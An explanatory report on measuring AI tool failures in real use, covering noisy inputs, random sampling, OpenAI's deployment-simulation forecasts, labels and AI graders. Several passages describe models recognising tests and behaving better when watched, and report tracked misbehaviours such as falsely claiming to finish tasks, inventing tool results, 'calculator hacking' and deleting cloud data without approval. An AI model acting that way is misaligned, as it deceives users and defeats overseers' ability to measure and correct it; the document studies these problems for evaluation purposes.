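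People also react to presentation, though not always to the same features as models. An earlier study, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), compared four models with 36 medical students on 800 clinical texts. The models were more sensitive to gender and tone, while the students were more affected by format. The students recommended fewer tests and more home care when they read a case as an AI-written summary or a simulated conversation. The summaries may have lost or played down some details. A summary can change what its reader decides, so testing a summarising tool's text alone isn't enough.

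### Irrelevant context

A tool that searches documents or reads a long email thread receives a lot of material that is irrelevant to the question. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, built a test called NoisyBench to measure how such material affects answers. It takes questions from 11 existing data sets and adds a random document, a random chat history or a "hard" distractor. A language model wrote the hard distractors based on the questions, so they look relevant but don't help with the answers.

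Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, averaged 77.8 without distractors. Its average fell to 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with a random chat and 48.0 with a hard distractor. These are harmonic means, which give extra weight to the lowest scores. With an ordinary average, the hard distractor lowered the score from 80.2 to 57.0, a drop of about 23 points instead of about 30.

Scores fell much more on some tasks than on others. With hard distractors, Gemini's score on competition mathematics fell only from 87.7 to 83.2, but its score on questions that require combining several documents fell from 84.0 to 33.0. The second task is closer to what many workplace tools do. The models' ranking also changed. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was almost six points behind Gemini on clean inputs but two points ahead with hard distractors.

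The 48.0 is best read as a stress-test result, since few email threads contain text written to mislead. The random chat history is closer to what an office tool might receive by accident, and it still lowered Gemini's score by 15 points. Giving models search tools and a calculator raised their scores on clean inputs but lowered them on noisy ones. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to misplaced trust in tool results and to early mistakes that carry over into later steps.

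### Missing facts

Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, removed one category of information at a time from medical exam questions to find out which mattered most. On the main question set, models lost the most accuracy without test results or physical examination findings, and the least without details such as age and occupation. On a harder set, they lost the most without the patient's account of the symptoms. The study tested older models.

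A patient writing from home usually can't provide test results or examination findings. A good tool would detect that this information is missing, but a highly accurate one may not. *PSEBench* (2026) tested models on sorting reports of patient-safety incidents, some with missing or ambiguous facts. OpenAI's GPT-5 was highly accurate in its verdicts but almost never referred an ambiguous case to a person.

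The most direct evidence on missing facts comes from an experiment in which people had to supply the information themselves. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios to act out. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Each group gave 600 responses.

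When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and worse at naming conditions.

Transcripts show where the 60-point drop occurred. The models mentioned a relevant condition during the conversation in about 69% of cases on average, so roughly 26 points were lost before participants had any correct suggestion to act on. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never added more symptoms. Wording also affected the models' advice. Two participants described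 the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The rest of the loss came after the models had suggested a correct condition. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly better, at 39% correct. Participants could not tell the false positives from the correct suggestions, so they left many correct ones out of their final answers.

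Doctors deal with incomplete accounts by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A test that supplies the whole case in one message can't show whether a tool would ask the right questions.

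### Invented noise and real noise

Most of this evidence comes from noise invented by researchers or language models, and real noise may affect tools differently. Researchers in image recognition met this problem first. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Models that coped well with artificial distortions often did no better on natural changes, such as newly collected photographs. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collected ten data sets with changes that arise in practice, such as tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models trained in the standard way did substantially worse under these changes.

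Invented noise in text can be too harsh or odd. In *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (Mama, Sheri and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote patients' descriptions of their symptoms at three levels of noise. One "medium" example is a written message in which the patient compares themselves to a leaf in the wind, recalls a sunburn at the beach and includes "(chuckles)". The instructions for colourful wording in *Sense and Sensitivity* include the example sentence "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze", which few people would write. If a model responds wrongly to a sentence like that, the cause may be the strange English rather than the patient's tone.

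The kind of typing error can also affect accuracy. Hu and colleagues compared realistic errors, which replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key, with errors that replace it with a random letter. The realistic errors lowered accuracy by 3.1 points and the random ones by 3.6. This difference is small, so random typing errors are a tolerable substitute for real ones.

Simulated users are less informative than real ones. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with language models playing the participants. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with fewer than 34.5% for real people. Their success in a given scenario also had no relationship to real users' success in it, so the simulation didn't show which scenarios would cause trouble. The real participants were following a script and were not ill, so people with actual symptoms might behave differently.

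Perturbation tests are better at finding a weakness than at measuring how much it will matter in use. If adding an apology to a customer's message changes a tool's answer, the company has found a fault, even if customers rarely apologise. To estimate how many extra misses and false flags noise will cause, the company needs to know how often each kind of noise occurs in the messages it receives. If customers mistype 3% of their words, a test that garbles 20% of them will probably exaggerate the harm.

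## Building a test from real usage

If the company draws its test messages at random from the ones it has already received, the sample will contain each kind of noise, such as typos and apologies, about as often as customers produce it, so the company won't have to guess. The sample will also have roughly the right base rate of harmful messages, because nearly all of its messages will be harmless.

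### Why a random sample gives the right rate

A tool's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates on each kind of input, weighted by each kind's share of all inputs. In a uniform random sample of real usage, every input has the same chance of selection, so the shares match those in real use apart from chance variation. In a hand-written test set, the shares depend on which inputs the writer thought of.

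Suppose the company compares two versions of its tool on a hand-written test with equal numbers of three kinds of message:

| Kind of message | Share of real messages | Share of the test | Old version fails on | New version fails on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 33.3% | 1% | 2% |
| Angry or apologetic | 9% | 33.3% | 5% | 3% |
| Cut off | 1% | 33.3% | 40% | 20% |
| **Failure rate in the test** | | | **15.3%** | **8.3%** |
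| **Failure rate in real use** | | | **1.8%** | **2.3%** |

The test exaggerates the failure rates of both versions and makes the worse one look better. The new version nearly halves failures in the test but would raise them by about 30% in use, because it is worse at the ordinary messages that make up most of the traffic. Writing more test messages in the same proportions wouldn't fix this, but a larger random sample of real traffic would give a closer estimate of the true rate.

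The gap between the two kinds of test can be very large. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, gives results for both. On difficult prompts, built around cases that OpenAI's existing models handled badly, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's replies broke the rules on harassment. On conversations broadly representative of ordinary use, an estimated 0.056% did, a rate about 300 times lower.

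### Replaying past conversations

Past messages come with the old tool's answers, so a company that wants to test a new tool has to generate new ones. OpenAI does this on a large scale with a method it calls deployment simulation, which replays past real conversations with a new model to forecast how it will behave in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

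1. **Sample.** They draw users' messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with an existing model.
2. **Cut.** They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discard the rest.
3. **Generate.** The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
4. **Audit.** An automated search looks through the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking yet.
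5. **Freeze.** For each kind of failure, they fix the instructions for an AI grader and count the new replies that it marks. That share is the forecast.
6. **Compare.** After release, the same grader counts failures in real conversations with the new model.

The last step lets evaluators check the forecast. However, the same grader does both counts, so a close match doesn't show that the grader's verdicts are right.

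The method replays only one reply per conversation. The user's earlier messages were written in response to the old model, and the test doesn't include a user's response to the new model's reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. Replaying one reply may be enough to count bad replies, but it can't show what people do with good ones. Bean and colleagues' participants often left correct medical suggestions out of their final answers, which a replay ending with the model's suggestion would have missed.

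### How accurate were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations across four models released between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the newest, they tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence. Most of the others involved dishonest statements, such as presenting invented facts as true or falsely claiming to have finished a task, which are false positives for a tool that writes text.

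They compared the simulation with two simpler ways of forecasting. One used OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts, which covered nine of the 20 categories. The other assumed each failure would be as common as it had been with the previous model.

The simulation did best at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. The nine categories that both methods covered gave 27 cases to predict across three changes of model. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of those cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

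The difference is less impressive than it looks. Three of the difficult prompts' six errors concerned extremist content. No model had failed the difficult prompts on that topic, so they predicted no change each time. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the difficult prompts seven. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine.

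Forecasting the rate itself is harder. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues measure the error as a ratio, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. That was also the median error across their forecasts. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as failures per 100,000 replies.

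| Behaviour | Previous model's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

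The first forecast, that false statements about tools would become three times as common, was almost exactly right. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The behavior was 21 times as common as forecast. In the last three rows, the previous model's rate would have been a better guess than the simulation's forecast.

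Over all 20 categories, the simulation was no better than assuming last time's rates. It came closer in 11, but its average score was slightly worse, and the statistical test gave no evidence of an advantage (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in only three of the nine that were more stable. This is a reasonable defence, since large changes matter most for a decision about release. But nobody knows before release which categories will change, so nobody can tell which forecasts to prefer to the old rates.

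The simulation estimated GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than the difficult prompts did in six of the nine categories they shared. That result is also tentative, because Williams and colleagues corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

The team registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then improved the simulation and registered a second set on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published forecasts come from the second set. The first set showed no clear advantage over last time's rates either.

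The audit for new kinds of failure has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team's audit later detected it in a simulated release of that model. This was the only new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT conversations from the period, and it was fairly common, so the result doesn't show how well the audit would detect something rarer.

### Where the errors came from

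A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the real product or because users start to send different messages. Williams and colleagues separated these errors after release, using real conversations with GPT-5.4. First they replayed GPT-5.4 on those conversations. If the replay were accurate, the failure rate would match the real one, so any gap beyond chance comes from the replay environment. Then they compared this replay with the original one, which used conversations from GPT-5.2. Both replays used the same model and environment, so the remaining gap comes from the change in traffic.

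The two errors multiply. If the replay environment halves the rate of some failure and the older conversations raise it by half, the forecast will be 75% of the true rate. This is closer than either error alone would put it, because the two partly cancel.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the replay environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, and they have since fixed it. A company could have a similar problem with a tool that looks up a customer's account. If the replay uses the account as it is today instead of as it was when the message arrived, the tool may give a wrong answer where it would have given a right one in real use, or the reverse.

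Changes in traffic caused smaller errors, but these may be harder to remove. A new feature, a news event or the start of a school term can change what people ask. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues concluded that the newest conversations probably give the best forecasts. A trial in silent mode, which uses live data but hides the outputs, avoids the delay altogether.

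OpenAI has since used the method routinely and changed how it reports the results. For its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI replayed the same conversations with both the old and the new model and compared the two replays, so that any flaw in the environment that affects both models equally cancels out. The control run in a perturbation test similarly accounts for answers that change by themselves. As a check, OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5. The replayed rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour.

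Those figures measure how realistic the replay was, not how accurate the forecasts were. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. The comparison after release distinguishes this method from an ordinary test, and a developer can make it only if it keeps an old version of its measurements running.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

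Language models can often recognise a test, and replaying real conversations makes this harder. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will underestimate how often it fails in use. For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and 0.1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of test conversations, its measured failure rate will be about 0.11%. If it also mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in use will be about 0.96%, nearly nine times higher.

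OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already somewhat influenced the results of tests of their behaviour. A simple scoring tool, such as one that calculates a patient's risk from blood pressure and temperature, doesn't have this problem.

To measure test recognition, Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the same model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. This detector classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from six groups of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations misclassified as tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

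A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so the team also searched the model's written reasoning. In 26.8% of tests designed to provoke scheming, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones.

Newer models recognise replays more often, at least in coding work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a series of actions. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models received the same tasks, so much of the difference probably reflects the models themselves. The rate in the original work was 0.76%, but this is an imperfect baseline because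 that work came from a mixture of models.

The replay produced 73 flags for serious misbehaviour by Sol and 34 for Astra, a drop of 53%. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, the drop was about 57%. Awareness that appeared in the models' reasoning therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, but the models may also have recognised tests without writing it down. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Astra in artificial scenarios, found test awareness in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about how the model would really behave.

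Work outside OpenAI has concentrated on making tests harder for models to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute used its own staff's sessions with Anthropic's coding agent as examples of real use. The study distinguishes tests that models recognise because the environment looks artificial, which better simulation can fix, from tests they recognise because the task itself is suspicious. Suspicious tasks may be unavoidable, because in real use models probably don't yet do many of the high-stakes tasks that worry the institute.

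*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method called LURE, which replays a real agent session and adds a test request at the end. LURE can test dangerous situations that ordinary users rarely create, but because the tester chooses the request, the results don't estimate how often failures happen. Researchers can also use *EvalDetectBench* (2026) to compare how well models recognise tests. It contains 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use.

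### Agents that use tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests to other systems, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. Those files and systems will have changed before the replay. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. To make the simulation realistic, they gave this model the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. They then showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these resources and 49.5% of the time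 when it had them, while random guessing would give 50%.

That result is probably somewhat optimistic, because the team had tuned the simulator against the same judge over eight rounds, although they also strengthened the judge along the way. In later replays with a newer judge, the simulated version won 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

Some evidence suggests that forecasts for agents are useful. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted from a replay that the model would take seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. When the company monitored its own staff's use of the model, it saw increases similar in size to those it had predicted.

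### Public conversations as a substitute

Only a chatbot's developer has its users' recent conversations. Outside researchers can instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat offered free access to OpenAI's models of the time to people who agreed to the release of their anonymised chats.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three newer models and compared the failure rates with those in real use. The replayed rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside group could use WildChat to estimate roughly which failures are common, but not to detect a 50% rise in a failure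 rate.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked more closely at where the substitute fails. About 67% of the WildChat conversations in their sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. Few resemble the long tasks that people now give to agents. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most closely connected to agents, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. That ratio is hard to reconcile with the average error they give for eight categories that include those six, which is a factor of only 3.6. A few extreme misses or a different way of averaging may explain the discrepancy. The direction of the result still makes sense, because a model has few chances to lie about tools in a conversation without them.

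Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which can show that it had identified a statement as false. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised Sheahan and Carroll's average error for those eight categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Public conversations allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four laboratories and used GPT-5.4 to identify any misbehaviour. The resulting ranking was almost identical to that from Petri, an Anthropic testing tool that generates its own scenarios, for the 11 models with results from both. This agreement is surprising because Petri is designed to find rare, serious misconduct, while WildChat consists mostly of ordinary chat. Both may be measuring general quality more than serious danger. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge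 that GPT-5.4 may favour models from OpenAI, its developer, although a second OpenAI judge produced nearly the same ranking.

### Whose conversations are missing

A random sample represents only the conversations it was drawn from. Williams and colleagues used conversations from people who let OpenAI improve its models with their data. They left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, business accounts and all use through OpenAI's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own products. Many workplace tools fall into those last two groups. The published failure rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a language model would fail when summarising case files for a benefits office. To measure that, the office would need to replay its own files through the model.

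Such files are full of personal information. OpenAI's system automatically removed identifying details before the replay, and OpenAI published only totals and statistical comparisons. These steps protect users, but removing details can also distort the test. In one replay, GPT-5.5 was flagged more often than its predecessor for apparently inventing facts, and OpenAI suspects that removing personal details caused some of the flags. For example, if a customer's name is missing from the conversation, a reply that mentions a name may look like an invention.

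### Rare failures

A sample can also be too small to contain the failures that matter most. If a failure occurs at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This falls to 5% when n × p is about 3, so a tester needs about 3 ÷ p samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. With 100,000 samples, as Sheahan and Carroll note, the failure rate has to be at least about 0.003% for the tester to have that chance.

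| True failure rate | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing one case | Samples to expect 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 33,000 (about 0.003%) | 100,000 | 3.3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 billion |

One case shows that a failure can happen, but it isn't enough to estimate its rate precisely. A single case in 100,000 replies is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 per 100,000. With 100 cases, the estimate is usually within about 20% of the true rate. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it still uses deliberately difficult tests for rare and severe dangers.

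An audit needs more than one example of an unknown kind of failure to find it, since a single odd reply is easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, 700,000 conversations were only enough to rule out new kinds that occur at a rate above about 0.003%.

The same limits apply to a small company, where a random sample measures false alarms more precisely than misses. If staff check a random 1,000 of the 10,000 messages that arrive in a week, about 990 will be harmless and only about ten will report a fault. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 99 of the harmless messages and catches eight of the ten reports. The false positive rate is then 10%, give or take two points. Sensitivity is 80%, but the true figure could be between about 44% and 97%. To measure sensitivity more precisely,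 the company could check several weeks of messages in full, or use weighted sampling, which picks likely fault reports more often and corrects for this afterwards.

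## Finding out which flags were wrong

Real messages arrive without correct answers attached, so someone has to decide which ones actually reported a fault before the company can count its tool's errors. Evaluators call each recorded answer a label, and they score the tool by comparing its output with the label. If the label is wrong, they can count a correct flag as an error or a mistake as correct.

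When real cases are rare, a few wrong labels can ruin the measurement. Suppose a labeller recognises all 100 fault reports among the week's 10,000 messages but also mislabels 1% of the 9,900 harmless ones as faults. That adds 99 false cases to the 100 real ones. The tool correctly leaves most of those 99 unflagged, but each unflagged one counts as a miss, so its measured sensitivity falls from 90% to about 48%.

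Labels would be better if several people read every message carefully, but few companies can afford that. Most look for cheaper labels in their own records, later events or the output of another AI model.

### Dismissed alerts at GitHub

GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, searches that code for passwords, access keys and other credentials left there by mistake. Many strings only look like credentials, so developers waste time on false alerts. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* (2026) describes how a team tested a language model that assesses each suspicious string so that the system can suppress false alerts.

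Developers' responses to alerts don't reliably show which alerts were wrong. A developer may dismiss or resolve a correct alert because they have already replaced the credential, decided to accept the risk, or need to clear an alert that is blocking other work. Suppose that 40 of 100 dismissed alerts concerned real credentials. If evaluators label all 100 as false alarms, a model that suppresses every one gets a perfect score despite missing 40 real credentials, while a model that correctly keeps only those 40 appears to have a false positive rate of 40%. GitHub recommends treating records of developers' responses as signals and reviewing the important or ambiguous ones by hand.

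The test inputs included the code around each suspicious string because the deployed model would see that code too. This exposed an error that a cleaner test would have missed. In GitHub's simplified example, the model has to assess a value called "candidate_value", but a nearby line contains a harmless documentation sample called "example_token". The sample's name sounds more like a credential, so the model may assess the sample instead and give a plausible explanation for its answer.

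The team treated the two kinds of error differently, because hiding a real credential can do more harm than asking a developer to look at one more alert. It aimed to raise precision, but a version could go forward only if any drop in recall stayed within a range fixed in advance and its speed, cost and reliability were acceptable. Among the versions that met these conditions, the team chose the one that removed the most false positives.

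To improve the system, the team read samples of its errors and sorted them by likely cause, such as the model, its instructions, missing context or a wrong label. The team changed one major thing at a time and reran the test after each change. The final system produced 95% fewer false positives on the test data, with recall still above the floor.

This is a large improvement, but it applies only to that data set. GitHub doesn't give the floor, the number of alerts or the resulting precision. Some of the gain may be specific to the examples the team studied while improving the system. The figure doesn't show how many false alerts developers receive in live use, or whether they now take the remaining alerts more seriously. GitHub presents the figure as enough evidence to begin a live experiment, but reports no results from one.

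The floor is necessary because precision hardly changes when a filter removes a few real cases. If a filter removed 95% of the customer-message company's 495 false flags and kept all 90 true ones, precision would rise from 15% to 78%. If it also removed nine of the true flags, precision would still be 77%, but the company would miss 19 reports a week instead of ten.

### Outcomes that come late or change

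Later events can provide a label that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If a customer's charger catches fire, the earlier message about it overheating was probably a real fault report. But it is hard to decide how long to wait. Suppose the tool flags messages about 100 chargers, and 20 of them fail within a month and 50 within a year. Precision is then 20% or 50%, depending on the cut-off. A new version of the tool may look worse than last year's only because the chargers it flagged have had less time to fail. Waiting many years is also a problem, because some chargers will develop new faults unrelated to the message.

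An alert can also change the outcome that evaluators later use to judge it. Suppose a hospital tool flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would become seriously ill without treatment. Nurses respond quickly and prevent 30 of these cases. The records then show only 10 patients who became seriously ill, so the tool appears to have a precision of 10% instead of 40%. A new model trained on these records could also give low scores to patients like the 30 whom the nurses helped.

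The bias can go the other way if the label comes from a test that staff order because of the alert. Flagged patients get the test, and some turn out to be ill. Similar patients without a flag may never be tested and stay in the records as healthy, so they don't count as misses and the tool's sensitivity looks too high. Running the tool in silent mode prevents both effects, because staff can't respond to flags they don't see, but it also withholds warnings that could have helped patients. A randomised trial avoids the bias by comparing how patients fare with and without the alerts.

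### When experts disagree

Experts who look at the same case often give different answers. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 US physicians compare pairs of AI answers on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness. When two physicians rated the same pair, they agreed 74% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, which a measure called Cohen's kappa takes into account:

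kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. Feng and colleagues used a version that gives partial credit for near agreement. It was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the criteria and only 0.09 on the fifth, how easily a reader could verify the answer. Two doctors could therefore give quite different verdicts on the same tool.

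Some disagreements between reviewers are oversights. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people look for defects in 80 conversations with an AI assistant that takes food and drink orders. They agreed on 90% of the conversations. But most had no defects, so the two would have agreed on 74% by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61. One person found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine. In seven of their eight disagreements, one of them had missed a real defect. A company that relies on a single reviewer will probably undercount its tool's errors.

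### Counting the misses

Staff open all 585 flagged messages anyway, so they can count false alarms as they work. They don't open the 9,415 unflagged messages, which include the ten misses. Medical researchers have the same problem. Walter points out in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* that doctors usually do a confirmatory test only on people who have already tested positive.

Suppose staff check 500 of the unflagged messages at random. Nearly 60% of the time they will find no misses. Finding none in 500 is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3 in 500, or 0.6%, which would mean about 56 misses among the 9,415 unflagged messages. The tool would then have caught 90 of 146 reports, a sensitivity of 62%. If staff find one miss, they will estimate that there are about 19 among all the unflagged messages, and that sensitivity is 83%. The true sensitivity is 90%, but a check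 of this size can't produce an estimate between 83% and 100%.

Weighted sampling makes better use of the same 500 checks. Many misses score just below the threshold, so staff check a larger share of those messages and a smaller share of the low-scoring ones. To correct for the uneven selection, they weight each miss by one divided by its chance of selection, π:

estimated misses = sum of (1 ÷ π) over all the misses found

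In the hypothetical week below, eight of the ten misses scored just below the threshold.

| Unflagged messages | Number | Actual misses | Checked | Weight of each miss found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 415 | 8 | 200 | 2.1 |
| All others | 9,000 | 2 | 300 | 30 |

The chance of finding no misses drops from nearly 60% to about 0.5%. If staff find four misses just below the threshold and none elsewhere, they estimate 8.3 misses in total and a sensitivity of 92%. The typical error of the estimate falls from about 13 misses to about 8.

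This works only if the tool's scores are a good guide to where the misses are. A vague half-sentence about a dangerous charger may get a very low score, and staff now check fewer low-scoring messages. If they check 300 of the 9,000 low-scoring messages and find no misses, there could still be about 90 in the 9,000. Finding one miss would add 30 to the estimated total and lower the estimated sensitivity in this example from 92% to 70%. The company could reduce this uncertainty by combining the checks from several weeks.

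### AI graders

An AI grader is a language model that labels another system's outputs. It can read all 10,000 messages, but its labels may be wrong too. Graders tend to do well when the question is narrow and they have a correct answer to compare against. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used a grader to check whether reported security flaws matched known ones. The grader agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 reports. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) used one to compare answers to legal questions with official answers. That grader agreed with people 88.3% of the time but was stricter, accepting 62.1% of the answers while people accepted 72%.

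Open-ended medical answers are harder to grade. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared AI graders with physicians on five tasks. On three of them, the best model for the task agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, or slightly more often. On the other two, even the best model agreed with physicians less often than that. On one diagnostic task, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians on 68% of answers, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 30% or less. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement in many settings, but agreement varied widely with the task, scoring instructions and model.

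Graders can also be consistently lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI graders accepted more answers than the stricter of two clinicians did. Some graders may also favour their own answers. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 did, although physicians had ranked its answers last, but Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in the three leading models they tested. The AI graders in Feng and colleagues' study generally agreed with physicians on which tool was best, but not on how the others ranked. OpenEvidence, which developed the top-ranked tool, supplied the questions and sent out the survey. This may have helped its tool win, but it matters less for comparing AI graders with physicians.

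Adding more AI graders has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) measured how well a panel of 32 models reproduced the spread of many people's answers to language questions. The panel did about as well as two to four randomly chosen human answers. By the paper's extrapolation, adding more models of the same kind would hardly help.

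More test questions don't solve the problem either. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) shows that if a single grader scores some systems too generously, scoring more answers doesn't average out the bias. Asking the grader which of two answers is better almost removed this bias, but a system's answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when it was shown first than when it was shown second. Evaluators can balance out this order effect by showing each pair in both orders.

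A grader may also detect a defect that never gets reported. Zhang and colleagues studied an ordering assistant with an AI grader that scored intent, personalisation and "brand voice", and a separate check that decided whether each conversation passed. In one batch of 100 computer-generated conversations, people found 23 defects, but the check failed none of the conversations. In a set of 220, the grader wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order. The scoring form had no category for such problems, so the grader put 113 of them under brand voice, and the final check ignored the scores anyway. The low catch rate is therefore mostly evidence that the grader was badly connected to the final check, not that the model couldn't recognise defects.

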